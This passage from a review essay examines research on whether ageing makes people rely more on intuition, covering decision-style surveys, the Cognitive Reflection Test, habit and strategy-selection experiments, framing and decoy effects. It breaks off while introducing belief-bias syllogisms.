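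The surveys give little support to the idea that older people who deliberate less hand decisions over to others or put them off, rather than becoming more intuitive. *A systematic review and meta-analysis of the association between age and degrees of avoidant decision-making style* combined 19 studies with 7,969 participants and found that older people described themselves as slightly less avoidant. It counted reliance on others as a partial form of avoidance. Delaney and colleagues found no clear relation between age and the dependent profile, although they mention earlier studies in which older adults were more likely to delegate or postpone a choice. The questionnaire's dependent style does not separate asking a doctor for advice from asking a doctor to decide very well.

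### Do older people enjoy thinking less?

Need for cognition is a better-defined preference than decision style. Questionnaires measure it with statements such as "I would prefer complex to simple problems". If older people deliberate less because they have come to enjoy it less, need for cognition should fall with age, perhaps along with fluid intelligence.

Need for cognition, the tendency to seek out and enjoy effortful thinking, doesn't seem to fall with age in the same way as fluid intelligence. *Does Need for Cognition Have the Same Meaning at Different Ages?* (2016), which analysed data from 5,004 people aged 18 to 99, started from the premise that need for cognition and cognitive ability have dramatically different age trends. In a sample of 200 British adults, older people had lower fluid and higher crystallized ability, but age was unrelated to need for cognition or to how often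 people took part in mentally demanding activities.

The belief bias study described earlier is one exception. Need for cognition helped to explain the difference between its young and older adults, so the two groups must have differed in need for cognition. Small experiments often compare university students with older people who answered an advertisement, so a gap in need for cognition may reflect who signed up rather than age.

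A stable score could also hide a change in how much reasoning a person seeks out. A woman who enjoyed chess problems at 40 and enjoys the newspaper's harder crossword at 80 might agree at both ages that she likes complex problems. If the problems she finds complex have become easier, she is seeking out less reasoning even though her answer is the same. This is presumably one reason for asking whether the questionnaire means the same thing to people of different ages.

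### What self-reports cannot show

Questionnaires measure people's impressions of how they think. Delaney and colleagues point out that these impressions may not match how people actually think, and that people may give the answer that sounds better. Most people would rather be careful than hasty, and being careful may matter more to a 75-year-old's self-image than to a 25-year-old's.

Age also makes self-reports of deliberation harder to interpret. An older person who reads slowly will take longer over a decision without thinking about it any harder, and may truthfully deny making quick decisions. Older and younger people also have different "important decisions" in mind. A 28-year-old may be thinking of whether to move in with someone, and a 78-year-old of whether to have a hip replaced. If hospitals give their patients leaflets and two consultations, the older person will report more deliberation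 because the hospital prompted it.

All of these surveys were also cross-sectional. People now in their seventies may have been less impulsive than today's young adults at every age, so even the clearest result, the decline in snap decisions, may partly be a cohort effect.

### The Cognitive Reflection Test

Tests of behaviour avoid some of these problems. The most popular is the Cognitive Reflection Test (CRT). If older people stop at their first thought more often than younger people do, they should be more likely to answer its bat-and-ball problem with "ten cents" instead of the correct "five cents".

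A low score alone doesn't show that someone relied on intuition, because people can also get the problem wrong in other ways. Someone might notice that ten cents can't be right, try to work out the answer, and end up with 15 cents. So researchers also look at what share of people's errors are intuitive.

Suppose a younger group makes 20 errors, 14 of them intuitive, and an older group makes 40, 24 of them intuitive. The older group has given more intuitive answers, but they make up a smaller share of its errors, 60% against 70%. Most of the difference between the groups could then come from trouble with the sums. If older people's main problem were stopping too early, we would expect intuitive answers to make up a larger share of their errors.

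Researchers compared students and other young adults aged 17 to 35 with paid volunteers aged 60 to 80 in this way. The older adults got fewer answers right in two samples. On the original three-item test, intuitive answers made up a larger share of the older adults' errors than of the younger adults' errors, as expected if people rely more on intuition as they age. But on a longer, seven-item version, intuitive answers made up a larger share of the younger adults' errors.

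If adding four similar puzzles reverses the result, it is hard to argue that age makes people more intuitive in general. The researchers did not rule out a more intuitive style in older adults, but they thought lower numeracy (skill with numbers) could also explain the gap in scores. People who solve one CRT item are normally more likely to solve the others, which justifies adding up the items and treating the total as a measure of reflection. The items were much less consistent with one another in the older group, so the total seems to measure any single trait less well in older people.

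Numeracy confounds the CRT at any age. Shane Frederick, who introduced the test, thought that noticing the error in the bat-and-ball problem was practically the same as solving it. *Cognitive reflection vs. calculation in decision making* challenged this with two studies that separated checking an intuition from doing the calculation. Numeric ability was the main explanation for why people with high CRT scores also made better decisions. If the ball costs *x*, then *x* + (*x* + 1) = 1.10, so 2*x* = 0.10 and *x* = 0.05. This is easy for a student who did algebra last year. A retired shop manager who last did algebra in 1968 may sense that ten cents is wrong, fail to find a better answer, and write down ten cents. That answer would count as intuitive even though the manager had deliberated.

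Response times also suggest that wrong answers don't come mainly from people not bothering to think. Among 391 people who took the three-item test, time spent was only weakly related to accuracy. If lack of effort were the main cause of errors, people who took longer should have been clearly more accurate.

Familiarity with the questions also affects scores. Mækelæ and Pfuhl (2019), in *Deliberate reasoning is not affected by language*, replaced the first and last items of the seven-item test because pilot data suggested that they were too well known, or depended on age and knowledge of economics. A student who has seen the bat-and-ball problem in a lecture can give the right answer from memory. Among the 473 people in their study, those who reported more effort scored somewhat higher on a broader set of reasoning problems, with a correlation of 0.23. Effort therefore seems to matter in problems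 of this kind, but we can't infer it from the score, especially when comparing groups that differ in schooling and practice as much as students and pensioners do.

### How hard is it to override a first impression?

Easier tasks don't require arithmetic. Na, Huang and Park (2017), in *When Age and Culture Interact in an Easy and Yet Cognitively Demanding Task*, showed people 64 words and asked whether each one named a living thing. Most of the living things were animals, such as a bear, but six were things that don't move about, such as seaweed. We tend to associate life with movement, so people have to override a first impression to classify seaweed correctly.

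The participants were 105 Americans and 98 Chinese Singaporeans, about half in their twenties and half between 61 and 78. Everyone was slower on the six awkward words, and the delay was larger for older people, especially those with lower scores on tests of speed, memory and reasoning. But accuracy was between 96% and 99% in every group and did not differ by age. The older participants evidently overrode the misleading impression but needed longer to do it.

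Part of older people's larger delay may come from general slowing. Suppose younger people take 700 milliseconds for "bear" and 770 for "seaweed". If older people take 40% longer over everything, they take 980 and 1,078 milliseconds, so the delay grows from 70 to 98 milliseconds even if intuition influences both groups equally.

General slowing doesn't so easily explain the other main result, that the delay was larger among older people in Singapore than in the United States, while young adults in the two countries did not differ. Once Na and colleagues adjusted for education, the older Singaporeans did no worse than the older Americans on the cognitive tests. The researchers attribute the difference in delay to East Asian cultures' greater encouragement of intuitive reasoning, and found that it was related to how strongly people endorsed tradition, conformity and security. If they are right,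 how much older people rely on intuition depends partly on where they grew up, so an average effect of age from one country may not apply in another.

The experiment used only six words, and its participants were all healthy, with at least ten years of schooling. The task was also deliberately easy. On a harder one, the same people might have run out of time or patience and gone with their first impression. But the experiment does show that an intuition can become harder to override without people following it more often.

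### Habit

Some of the clearest claims about age and automatic behaviour come from research on habits, defined there as responses that a cue triggers directly, whether or not the person still wants the result. *Switching Gears* (Hennessy, Pace and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of driving to a friend's old address after the friend has moved.

The study included 25 younger adults (average age 21) and 25 older adults (average age 67). Each participant played a computer game as a hungry pedestrian collecting ice creams from delivery trucks. Over 24 rounds, they learned to press a key for trucks with valuable ice creams and to do nothing for the others. Then some of the values changed, so a truck that used to be worth ignoring might now carry something valuable, and vice versa. People acting from habit would respond to these trucks as before.

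Younger participants had 500 or 800 milliseconds to respond. Older participants had 800 or 1,100, which was meant to make up for slower processing. Both age groups made about 21 percentage points more errors when a truck's value had changed, and overall there was no significant difference between the groups. They differed only when a truck had become valuable and people had the longer time limit. In that situation younger adults did about 30 points better, as the longer limit helped them a great deal but did not help the older adults.

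Hennessy and colleagues take this as a sign that older adults stick to their habits when younger ones can adjust, but there are reasons to doubt that. If older people were simply more governed by habit, they should also have kept pressing the key for trucks that had lost their value, but they did no worse than the young on those trucks. The older group was also less sure of which truck carried which ice cream, scoring 82% at the end of training against the younger group's 99%. Someone who has forgotten what a truck carries can't respond to a change in its value, whether or not they also have a habit to overcome.

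The gap remained after Hennessy and colleagues adjusted for working memory scores. This is limited evidence that working memory doesn't explain the gap, because the older participants scored no lower than the younger ones on the working memory test, and if anything a little higher, which left little age difference to adjust for. Three older people had also dropped out because they found the game too difficult. Hennessy and colleagues describe an earlier experiment with the same kind of game that found greater reliance on habit in people with an average age of 71, so there may be a real effect that 50 participants were too few to establish.

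Even a clear effect would not settle the question about beliefs. Habit can be a source of intuition, but many habits involve no judgement. The driver who turns up at the old address doesn't believe that the friend still lives there, and would give the right address if asked. A habit in the experimental sense is also a response that fails to change when it should, whereas intuitive judgements can follow changes in the facts very closely. An experienced nurse's sense that a patient is getting worse, for example, is useful because it changes when the patient's condition does. Evidence that older people sometimes fail to press a key within about a second is therefore weak evidence about how they form opinions on, say, a new medicine.

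### Selective engagement

Thomas Hess, one of the four psychologists behind the 2007 model, later developed the idea of selectivity into a separate theory. *Selective Engagement of Cognitive Resources* (2014) assumes that as people age, they have to work harder mentally to reach the same level of performance, and that the work tires them more. So they become more selective, saving their effort for matters they care about.

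The theory differs from the idea of a general shift towards intuition. For example, an older woman might buy the nearest washing powder and accept a newspaper's view of a distant election, but spend three weeks comparing care homes for her husband. Someone who saw only her supermarket choices would wrongly conclude that she had become more intuitive in general.

Systolic blood pressure, the higher of the two numbers in a reading, tends to rise when people exert themselves mentally, so it provides some of the most direct evidence on effort. Researchers gave a series of memory tests to 52 adults aged 18 to 30 and 57 aged 61 to 93, measured their blood pressure, and asked after each test how hard it had been. The harder an older person found a test, the smaller the rise in their blood pressure. The younger adults did not show this pattern. The older adults seem to have stopped trying when a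 test became too hard.

This is evidence of use that doesn't depend on what people say about their thinking style. But it concerns memory tests, which give people no intuitive answer to fall back on, so giving up on a list of words doesn't show that someone is relying on intuition.

In *Aging Stereotypes Moderate the Relationship Between Costs and Discounting*, Growney, O'Brien and colleagues (2019) used a task from economics to measure how much money 78 people aged 64 to 85 would give up to avoid a more demanding activity. For example, someone who would accept $3 for an easy task over $4 for a hard one values avoiding the extra effort at $1 or more. The participants' choices depended more on how difficult they thought the activity was than on how much effort they had spent, as measured by blood pressure. Their attitudes to ageing affected those perceptions. So some older people may avoid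 thinking hard more than any decline in their ability requires, because they expect to be bad at it.

*Longitudinal Relationships Between Resources, Motivation, and Engagement in Cognitively Demanding Activities* (Growney and Hess, 2019) followed 125 younger and 183 older adults between 2010 and 2016. When people's motivation for demanding activities rose, they reported doing more of them. Changes in emotional health and in senses such as sight and hearing predicted changes in motivation. A man who stops following complicated arguments at 80 may therefore need a hearing aid or treatment for depression, and a study that tested only his reasoning would miss this. However, participants reported their own activities, and people who take up something demanding may become more motivated because they enjoy it.

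If older people are holding back effort, giving them a reason to try should narrow the gap, and sometimes it does. *They Cannot, They Will Not, or We Are Asking the Wrong Questions*, a 2022 review of research on how people understand others, reports that age differences in recognising emotions and judging people disappeared when participants knew they would have to justify their judgements. This is hard to explain if the older participants had lost the ability.

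But motivation doesn't generally close the gap. In a meta-analysis of experiments on memory and on cognitive control, which is the ability to direct attention and hold back responses, incentives did not on average help older adults more than younger ones, though results varied a lot between experiments. In the memory experiments, older adults responded more to social and emotional rewards and younger adults more to money, so offering everyone $10 for a good score may mainly motivate the younger participants.

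### Does selective engagement reconcile the findings?

The theory fits several of the results above. Delaney and colleagues asked about important decisions, on which older people should be willing to spend effort, and they themselves suggest selective engagement as a reason older people reported fewer snap decisions. Puzzles about bats and balls matter little to the people solving them, so older people might be less inclined to check their answers. This would explain the three-item CRT result but not the seven-item result.

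Hess's account fits less well with the evidence on need for cognition. He expects people to lose intrinsic motivation for demanding thought as it takes more effort, but the questionnaires show no drop in motivation comparable to the decline in ability. Perhaps people still enjoy hard thinking in principle but do less of it, or perhaps the effort required rises less than he supposes.

The theory could also be made to fit any result. If older people deliberate less about something, we can say that they didn't care about it, and if they deliberate just as much, we can say that they did. To avoid this, researchers have to establish beforehand what matters to each participant, then show that the age gap in deliberation is larger for the things that don't. The experiments in which people had to justify their judgements come closest, because the experimenters controlled the reason for making an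 effort. But these experiments mostly concern judgements about other people, and we don't know whether older people would respond the same way when judging a claim about interest rates, for example.

### Capacity, preference and use

The evidence is best for the capacity to reason deliberately, which declines on average with age. It is reasonably good for the preference for intuition or deliberation, which seems to change much less. Evidence about how much people actually rely on intuition is thin, and it doesn't show a general increase with age. The most defensible claim is that older people probably put less effort into some tasks they find very hard or not worth the trouble, and that they take longer to override a misleading first impression even when they succeed.

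The question is hard to answer partly because researchers have measured different things as intuition. In the surveys, intuition mostly means deciding fast. In the CRT it means giving a particular wrong answer, in the word task a delay of a fraction of a second, and in the ice cream game failing to press a key. There is no strong reason to expect all of these to change together with age, so finding one of them in older people is little evidence of the others.

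A better test would give older and younger people problems that need no algebra and use the two-answer method De Neys describes, with a first answer under pressure and a second at leisure. If older people rely more on intuition, they should change their first answers less often, including the wrong ones. If their intuitions have become worse, their first answers should be less accurate. A CRT score combines these two problems, which call for different remedies. Someone who doesn't check their answers may only need a reason to do so, such as having to explain them to somebody else, whereas someone whose first answers have become less accurate would have to check more often just to stay as accurate as before.

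## Do simpler or more intuitive methods lead older people to worse decisions?

Older people's decisions aren't necessarily worse, even where they use quick or simple methods more often, because the accuracy of these methods depends on the situation. Most research on this concerns choices between products, health plans or gambles, because researchers can define the best option in advance.

### Looking at less information

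Older people tend to look at less information before they choose. *A Review of Decision-Making Processes* counts this among the most frequently replicated age differences in decision-making. Mata and Nunes (2010), in *When less is enough*, combined studies with a total of 1,304 participants and found that older adults searched 0.30 standard deviations less than younger adults on average, which is a small difference. If the amount people search follows a bell curve with the same spread in both groups, about 38% of older adults look at more information than the average younger adult.

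Mata and Nunes simulated choices in real consumer markets to estimate how much a shorter search worsens decisions. The losses in decision quality were small, and they concluded that older consumers can ignore some information without choosing much worse. The figure of 0.30 SD therefore describes how much people search, not how much worse their decisions are. A simulation also can't show whether real shoppers make good use of what they find, since they may misread a price or forget the first option by the time they reach the fourth.

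*Ecological rationality* (2012), a review of how decision methods fit their surroundings, helps explain why simpler methods can make decisions only slightly worse. Useful pieces of information often go together. A hotel with excellent reviews is probably also clean and well run, so checking those things separately adds little. Complicated methods can also give weight to accidental patterns in past cases, which makes them worse at predicting new ones.

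### When one cue is enough

Suppose someone who cares most about energy use is choosing between two washing machines. Machine A uses less energy, while machine B is quieter and holds more. The simplest method is to pick the machine that is better on the most important feature and ignore the rest, a rule that researchers call "take-the-best". A buyer using this rule would pick A.

A full weighing gives each machine points for every feature on which it is better. If energy is worth 4 points, quietness 2 and capacity 1, A scores 4 and B scores 3, so A is again the choice. With these points the two methods always lead to the same choice, because quietness and capacity together are worth less than energy.

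Now suppose energy is worth 4 points, quietness 3 and capacity 2. A still scores 4, but B scores 5. Someone who weighs all three features would choose B, while someone who follows the one-cue rule would choose A, the worse machine.

Even then, the rule fails only when the other machine is better on both remaining features. If either machine is equally likely to be better on each feature, this happens 25% of the time (0.5 × 0.5). If the machine with the better energy rating has a 70% chance of being better on each feature, it happens only 9% of the time (0.3 × 0.3). When the rule does fail, the buyer's machine is only one point worse.

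In a 2007 experiment with 163 participants, Mata, Schooler and Rieskamp tested whether people adjust their methods to the situation. The younger adults were aged 18 to 37 and the older ones 64 to 90, according to *Ecological rationality*. Some participants made decisions in which every cue was equally informative, so it helped to weigh them all. For others, the cues had a clear order of importance, and a simple rule worked just as well as weighing them all.

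Both age groups used simple rules more in the situation that suited those rules, but the older adults used them more than the younger adults did in both situations. The older adults also looked up less information and took longer over it. Differences in fluid intelligence accounted for these age differences, so the experiment is some of the better evidence that a lower ability to reason leads people to choose simpler methods. However, it was cross-sectional, so it doesn't show that anyone's methods became simpler as they aged.

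### Simpler methods or more mistakes?

More recently, Bolenz and Pachur (2024) did not find that older people use simpler methods to choose between gambles. In *Older adults select different but not simpler strategies than younger adults*, they reanalysed the choices that 60 younger and 62 older adults made in 105 problems. They estimated which of 11 strategies each person was using, and measured a strategy's complexity by the number of mental steps it takes. The average was 15.3 steps for younger adults and 15.4 for older adults.

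The two groups did seem to use different strategies. Older adults more often picked the gamble with the largest possible prize, or the one whose possible outcomes had the highest total. Both strategies ignore probabilities. Someone who chooses by largest prize will prefer a 5% chance of $100 to a 90% chance of $50, although the first gamble is worth $5 on average and the second $45. So a strategy can take as many steps as another and still leave out important information, such as probabilities.

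Bolenz and Pachur think the difference may reflect what older people want from a gamble, such as a chance at a big win, rather than a decline in ability. But their model predicted only 62% of people's choices, compared with the 50% expected from guessing between two options. A rival model that assumes no particular strategies fitted the choices better. The estimates of who used which strategy are therefore quite uncertain.

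Older people can also choose a suitable method and then apply it incorrectly. Mata, von Helversen and Rieskamp (2010) had younger and older adults learn from feedback which method worked. The older adults, aged 60 to 79, did particularly badly when the more demanding method was the right one. According to *Ecological rationality*, they had more trouble learning which method to use and made more errors in applying it.

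A Polish experiment separates fairly well which method people choose from how well they carry it out. Rydzewska, Nielek and colleagues (2024), in *Performance of aging consumers in an e-commerce product choice task*, asked 149 people to choose the best of three washing machines from a table like those in online shops, which listed six features and how important each one was. In half of the 64 choices, participants could find the best machine by using the one-cue rule, by counting which machine had the most winning features, or by weighing everything. In a quarter, the one-cue rule failed but counting worked, and in the remaining quarter only weighing everything worked.

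Accuracy fell with age even on the easy half of the choices, where the simplest rule gave the right answer, which suggests that using simpler rules was not older people's only problem. It also fell with age on the hardest choices, and the age gap did not grow significantly with difficulty. In the first 32 choices, people aged 19 to 30 were right 71% of the time, compared with 58% for those aged 65 to 76. The older group also took longer, so carelessness is an unlikely explanation. People with better visual working memory were more accurate. Age had no significant direct effect once the analysis included visual working memory, confidence with numbers and feelings of helplessness about infection (the study took place during the pandemic).

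Much of the age difference was already present in middle age. The middle-aged group (average age 48) was right 62% of the time, significantly less often than the younger group and not significantly more often than the older one. Declining fluid abilities may be part of the reason, since some, such as processing speed, start to decline well before 48. Younger adults may also have had more practice with comparison tables, in which case part of the gap is a cohort effect.

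### Feelings against details

*Following Your Heart or Your Head*, by Joseph Mikels and colleagues (2010), reports the experiment that people cite most often in support of older people relying on their feelings. In it, 60 younger and 60 older adults made health care choices that required them to keep several pieces of information in mind. Some had to focus on how each option made them feel and report those feelings before choosing. Others had to focus on the details and report those, and the rest received no special instructions.

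Older adults chose worse when they focused on details than when they focused on feelings or had no instructions, according to *Emotional and Deliberative Processes in Decision Making*, DePaul University's account of the research by Mikels's laboratory. Younger adults chose better when they focused on details than when they had no instructions. The age difference disappeared when everyone focused on feelings.

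The older adults also did better without any instructions than when they focused on details, so the clearest finding is that having to hold and report details made their choices worse. Many of them may have been using a method that suited them until the researchers told them to use another. Writers often summarise the result instead as showing that feelings improve older people's decisions.

How the researchers scored the choices also matters. *New perspectives for motivating better decisions in older adults* describes the task as choosing the health plan with the greatest number of positive attributes. A general feeling that a plan is good should be a fair guide to how many positive attributes it has. It would be a much worse guide to which plan is best if one attribute outweighed the rest, such as when an otherwise attractive plan didn't cover a drug the person took every day.

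Mikels later tested a case in which following feelings leads to worse choices. In a 2013 gambling experiment with Cheung, Cone and Gilovich, one option felt better but the other had a higher chance of winning, as with the two trays of marbles described earlier. Older adults made many more poor choices than younger adults. DePaul University attributed the difference to the older adults' more positive feelings rather than to weaker deliberation.

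This is a problem for the inference from declining fluid intelligence, because the older adults' intuition did mislead them, as the inference predicts, but apparently for a different reason. *Emotion, Aging, and Decision Making* describes a similar result from an experiment by von Helversen and Mata, in which people made decisions in sequence and had to judge when to stop searching. Older adults did worse, but their performance was unrelated to their deliberative ability. People in a better mood looked at fewer options, so older people may search less at least partly because they are content with what they have already found. Both results are associations, though, and people might also feel happier because they stopped searching sooner.

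### Overall impressions and stated odds

In 2010, Tara Queen and Thomas Hess compared how younger adults aged 17 to 28 and older adults aged 60 to 86 made two kinds of decision. NC State's *Study Shows Age Doesn’t Necessarily Affect Decisions* reports that the two groups did equally well when choosing an apartment by its overall positive attributes. In the other task, participants had to remember which attributes mattered after the researchers showed them a list of criteria and took it away. Older adults found this harder, although those with more education remembered the criteria better and made better choices.

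Younger adults remembered the apartments they had read about more accurately, and this accounted for much of the age-related variation in performance. Among participants who remembered the material accurately, older adults deliberated only somewhat less efficiently than younger ones. That comparison probably understates the age difference, because it excludes people who remembered the material poorly, and more of them were presumably old.

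Queen and Hess also had some participants think consciously before choosing and others think "unconsciously", which in this kind of research usually means doing a distracting task first. They found that unconscious thought suited decisions based on overall impressions. But other researchers, including Calvillo and Penaloza (2009) in *Are complex decisions better left to the unconscious*, have had trouble reproducing the supposed benefits of distraction. The finding that both age groups chose equally well by overall impression is more secure, because it doesn't depend on distraction improving anyone's choices.

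*Age differences in experiential and deliberative processes* (Huang, Wood and colleagues, 2015) compared 65 younger and 65 older adults on two gambling games. In the Columbia Card Task, players see the odds and the amounts they could win or lose. In the Iowa Gambling Task, they see neither, so they have to learn from their own wins and losses which packs of cards to choose from. Older adults did worse than younger adults on the Columbia task and about as well on the Iowa task. Numeracy and executive control, the ability to direct one's own thinking, explained the age difference on the Columbia task and were unrelated to results on the Iowa task.

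In the Iowa Gambling Task, older adults reported relying more on feelings than on deliberation, while younger adults reported using both about equally. This is one of the few experiments where older people reported a more intuitive approach and their performance was also measured. They did not do noticeably worse than the younger adults, but with 65 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a difference smaller than about half a standard deviation.

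A larger body of research points the other way. *Ecological rationality* reports a 2011 meta-analysis in which older and younger adults differed systematically in how much risk they took when they had to learn the odds from experience, but not when researchers told them the odds. *Risky choice in younger versus older adults* reports that, in such research, older adults looked too cautious in games that rewarded risk and too bold in games that rewarded caution. A general taste for risk or safety can't produce both results, but slower learning about which option is better can. The Iowa game therefore doesn't show that older people do well whenever a task relies on experience and feeling. They may need more rounds than younger people before their feelings about the options become accurate.

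### Does intuition itself decline?

Dexter, Grandchamp des Raux and Ossmy (2025), in *Reasoning decline during aging under familiar and unfamiliar physics*, tested people's everyday sense of how objects fall, roll and collide. People practise this intuition all their lives, so it should be a good candidate for one that lasts. In the study, 39 younger adults (average age 30) and 40 older adults (average age 70) looked at still scenes from a computer game and predicted whether a falling tool would send a red object into a green area.

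Excluding trials with obvious answers, younger adults were right 71% of the time and older adults 66%, where guessing would give about 50%. Halving or doubling the usual gravity in some of the game's trials did not significantly widen the age gap, so older adults seemed no worse at adjusting to unfamiliar physics.

The evidence for the age gap is weak. Dexter and colleagues report it as statistically significant, with a *p*-value of 0.043, but the test result they give, *F*(1, 77) = 3.57, corresponds to a *p*-value of about 0.06. The gap was also similar on obvious trials, where younger adults were right 88% of the time and older adults 82%, and on harder trials, where the difference was five points. This does not fit the researchers' conclusion that older adults struggle with complicated scenes but not simple ones. A more general difference, such as in eyesight or attention, could explain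 both gaps, but the researchers did not test either separately. Participants also had unlimited time, so they could use reasoning as well as intuition.

Research on recognition is more directly about what people believe. Many people who are asked whether Geneva or Thun has more inhabitants choose Geneva because they have heard of it. This gives them the right answer because people are more likely to have heard of larger cities. But recognition is a poor guide to how common a disease is. Most people have heard of leprosy, even though it has practically disappeared from Germany.

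*Ecological rationality* describes a 2009 study in which Pachur and colleagues put both kinds of question to younger adults aged 19 to 33 and older adults aged 65 to 86. Both groups relied on recognition more for cities than for diseases, so the older adults could still tell in general where it was useful. But they were worse than the younger adults at setting it aside for particular diseases, such as leprosy, and often judged the familiar disease to be the more common one. Lower fluid ability partly explained this difference.

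The problem here seems to be overriding an intuition, because everyone finds leprosy familiar. In an earlier experiment by Pachur and Hertwig, people also relied more on recognition when they had to answer quickly, which suggests that deciding when to ignore it takes time and effort. These findings are better evidence than most gambling studies that declining fluid intelligence makes beliefs less reliable, because the participants were judging a matter of fact. But they apply only when familiarity is misleading and the person knows enough to realise it.

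### Sunk costs

Older people seem to be less prone than younger people to the sunk-cost fallacy, which means carrying on with something because of what you have already spent on it. An example is staying at a dull film to get your money's worth, even though the money is gone whether you stay or leave. *Emotion, Aging, and Decision Making* cites a 2008 experiment on the fallacy by Strough, Mehta and colleagues as evidence that intuition can benefit older people's decisions.

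Older adults commit the sunk-cost fallacy less often, perhaps partly because they dwell less on negative information. People who are less troubled by a loss should find it easier to write off. If so, the positive outlook that misled older adults in Mikels's gambling experiment helps them here. Avoiding the fallacy also takes no calculation, so people with weaker working memory are at little disadvantage.

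### Framing

A framing effect occurs when people choose differently between the same options because the wording has changed. Suppose you have $100 and can either keep $40 for certain or take a gamble with a 40% chance of keeping it all. Described as losses, the same choice is between losing $60 for certain and taking a gamble with a 60% chance of losing everything. People often take the certain option in the first version and gamble in the second.

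Mikels and Reed found in 2009 that wording a choice in terms of gains influenced older and younger adults equally, while wording it in terms of losses influenced only the younger ones. This again fits the idea that older people react less emotionally to losses. But in 2006, Kim, Goldstein, Hasher and Zacks had found a larger framing effect in older adults, using a problem about a fatal disease. *The Relationship Between Cognitive Abilities and the Decision-Making Process* cites research in which older people were worse at resisting framing and their lower cognitive abilities explained the difference. *Risky choice in younger versus older adults* summarises research that found no consistent age difference.

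Sellers can frame a choice by offering a fully equipped product and letting buyers remove extras, instead of offering a basic one and letting them add extras. *Age differences in option choice* found that this framing influenced both older and younger adults.

Age doesn't predict well who will fall for a framing effect. Deliberation seems to help, since older adults choose more consistently across gain and loss wordings when researchers have them calculate the average value of each gamble, according to *New perspectives for motivating better decisions in older adults*. Asking them to use "critical thinking" instead of gut feelings also helps. In the example above, the certain option and the gamble are both worth $40 on average, so either choice is fine by that standard. The mistake is switching between them when only the wording has changed.

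### The attraction effect

Suppose a shop sells a light laptop for $900 and a heavier one for $600. It then adds a third for $650 that is as heavy as the $600 one and no better in any other way. Nobody has a good reason to buy the third laptop, but it makes the $600 one look like a bargain, and more people choose it. This is called the attraction effect, and the third laptop is the decoy.

Two papers, by Tentori and colleagues in 2001 and by Kim and Hasher in 2005, suggest that decoys influence older adults less than younger ones. In Kim and Hasher's experiment, a decoy influenced younger adults' choices about groceries but not older adults'. It influenced neither group's choices about extra credit on a course.

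Tentori and colleagues credited older adults with prudently ignoring the irrelevant option. But a decoy works only if people notice that it resembles one of the other options and is worse. Koscielniak, Rydzewska and Sedek (2018), in *The Attraction Effect in Decision Making*, suggest that older adults may resist it because they don't notice this, or because they don't want to spend effort on a hypothetical choice. When they reanalysed Kim and Hasher's data, they found that older adults chose the decoy more often in the grocery task, relative to the better option it resembled. In the example above, this would mean buying the $650 laptop.

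If this explanation is right, the older adults were more consistent partly because they processed the information less thoroughly. A person can therefore be free of a well-known bias and still choose badly, so counting the biases that affect older people is a poor way to measure how good their decisions are.

### When a different strategy looks like decline

Blanco, Love and colleagues (2016), in *Exploratory Decision-Making as a Function of Lifelong Experience, Not Cognitive Decline*, argue that when older people score lower, they may be using a reasonable strategy in an unusual environment rather than doing something less well. In their game, players repeatedly chose between two options, one of which was always worth 10 points more than the other. On each turn there was a 7.5% chance that the worse option would gain 20 points, making it the better one. Players saw only the value of the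 option they chose, so they had to check the other one from time to time.

In the first experiment, 58 adults aged 17 to 32 and 52 adults aged 60 to 88 played 200 turns each. The younger adults chose the better option 69.6% of the time and the older adults 66.4%, a difference of nearly half a standard deviation. Both groups checked on about 17% of turns, but the older adults became more likely to check the longer it had been since they last saw one option overtake the other, even if they had just checked. They behaved as if a change was becoming due, although the chance of one was the same on every turn.

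This strategy is a mistake in the game but sensible in much of life. The longer a traffic light has been red, the more likely it is to turn green soon, and milk that was fine yesterday is more likely to have gone off today if it is two weeks old. The strategy also takes effort, because players have to keep track of events over a longer period. Blanco and colleagues argue that older adults would have used an easier strategy if they had lacked the capacity to deliberate. Older adults' scores on tests of executive function also did not predict how well they did in the game.

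The second experiment, with 276 people online, included a version in which a change became more likely with each turn that passed without one. The chance started at 1% and rose by one percentage point each turn until a change happened. In this version, the older adults chose correctly 63.5% of the time and the younger adults 62.4%, which was not a significant difference. In the original version, the younger adults were ahead again, by 66.7% to 63.8%.

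This is good evidence that a lower score need not mean a lower capacity, because older adults fell behind in one version and kept up in another that required at least as much memory. The idea that experience caused their strategy is more speculative, since the researchers did not measure experience. The older adults also scored almost the same in both versions, so the gap closed because the younger group did worse in the changed version. If the older group's expectations suited that version better, we might have expected it to pull ahead. In the original version, the difference in timing between the age groups was weaker than in the first experiment and was not statistically significant.

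Blanco and colleagues also mention the possibility that everyone starts by expecting changes to become due, and that younger adults are quicker to drop this expectation when the game contradicts it. In that case, the strategy could come from experience, while older adults' failure to abandon it could reflect a decline in flexibility.

### Which tasks produce an age gap?

Memory demands are probably the best single guide to when older people make worse decisions. According to PsyPost's *Does aging affect decision making* (2015), researchers in Basel and Berlin found that older adults did just as well as younger ones in simple decisions but might do worse in more complex ones. How complex a decision is depends partly on its presentation. Rydzewska and colleagues' easiest choices required only a one-cue rule, but people still had to read and compare a table of 18 values, six for each machine.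 In Queen and Hess's harder task, letting participants keep the list of criteria would have removed much of the burden on memory without changing the decision.

Older people choose about as well as younger people when a general impression is a good guide, as it was for the apartments. They tend to do worse when the impression is misleading and they need to override it, as with leprosy. The main exceptions are decisions in which the misleading impression comes from a loss, such as money already spent on a bad film. Older people sometimes do better than younger people on these decisions.

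Age gaps are also likely when people must learn from feedback which method works, or notice that a familiar pattern no longer holds. A new phone system in which old habits cause mistakes is harder for an older person than a complicated one they have used for years.

The result can also depend on how much the decision matters to the person, as the theory of selective engagement predicts. *New perspectives for motivating better decisions in older adults* reports that older adults review positive and negative information more thoroughly when the stakes are high. Encouraging them to look at everything removed the age difference in how much positive and negative health care information people viewed. This instruction is more promising than telling them to concentrate on details and remember them, which made their choices worse in Mikels's 2010 experiment.

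In *Aging and Competence in Decision Making*, Bruine de Bruin (2018) points out that governments are giving people more responsibility for their own health care and retirement, which leaves older adults with more complicated decisions. An older patient might, for example, have to compare three unfamiliar treatments using a leaflet full of percentages. Queen suggests breaking such information into categories, so that people can choose the ones that matter most to them and look further into those. The patient could then start with side effects and rule out one treatment before reading more about the other two.

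## Are older people more likely to judge an argument by whether they believe its conclusion?

People get many of their beliefs from arguments. Belief bias is the tendency to judge an argument by whether its conclusion is believable instead of whether it follows from the premises. If older people deliberate less, they should be more prone to this bias, because checking whether a conclusion follows takes more effort than noticing that it sounds right.

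Psychologists measure belief bias with syllogisms, short arguments with two premises and a conclusion. A syllogism is valid if the conclusion must be true whenever the premises are true. There are four kinds:

| | Believable conclusion | Unbelievable conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| **Valid** | All fruit grows on plants. Lemons are fruit. So lemons grow on plants. | All fruit is sweet. Lemons are fruit. So lemons are sweet. |
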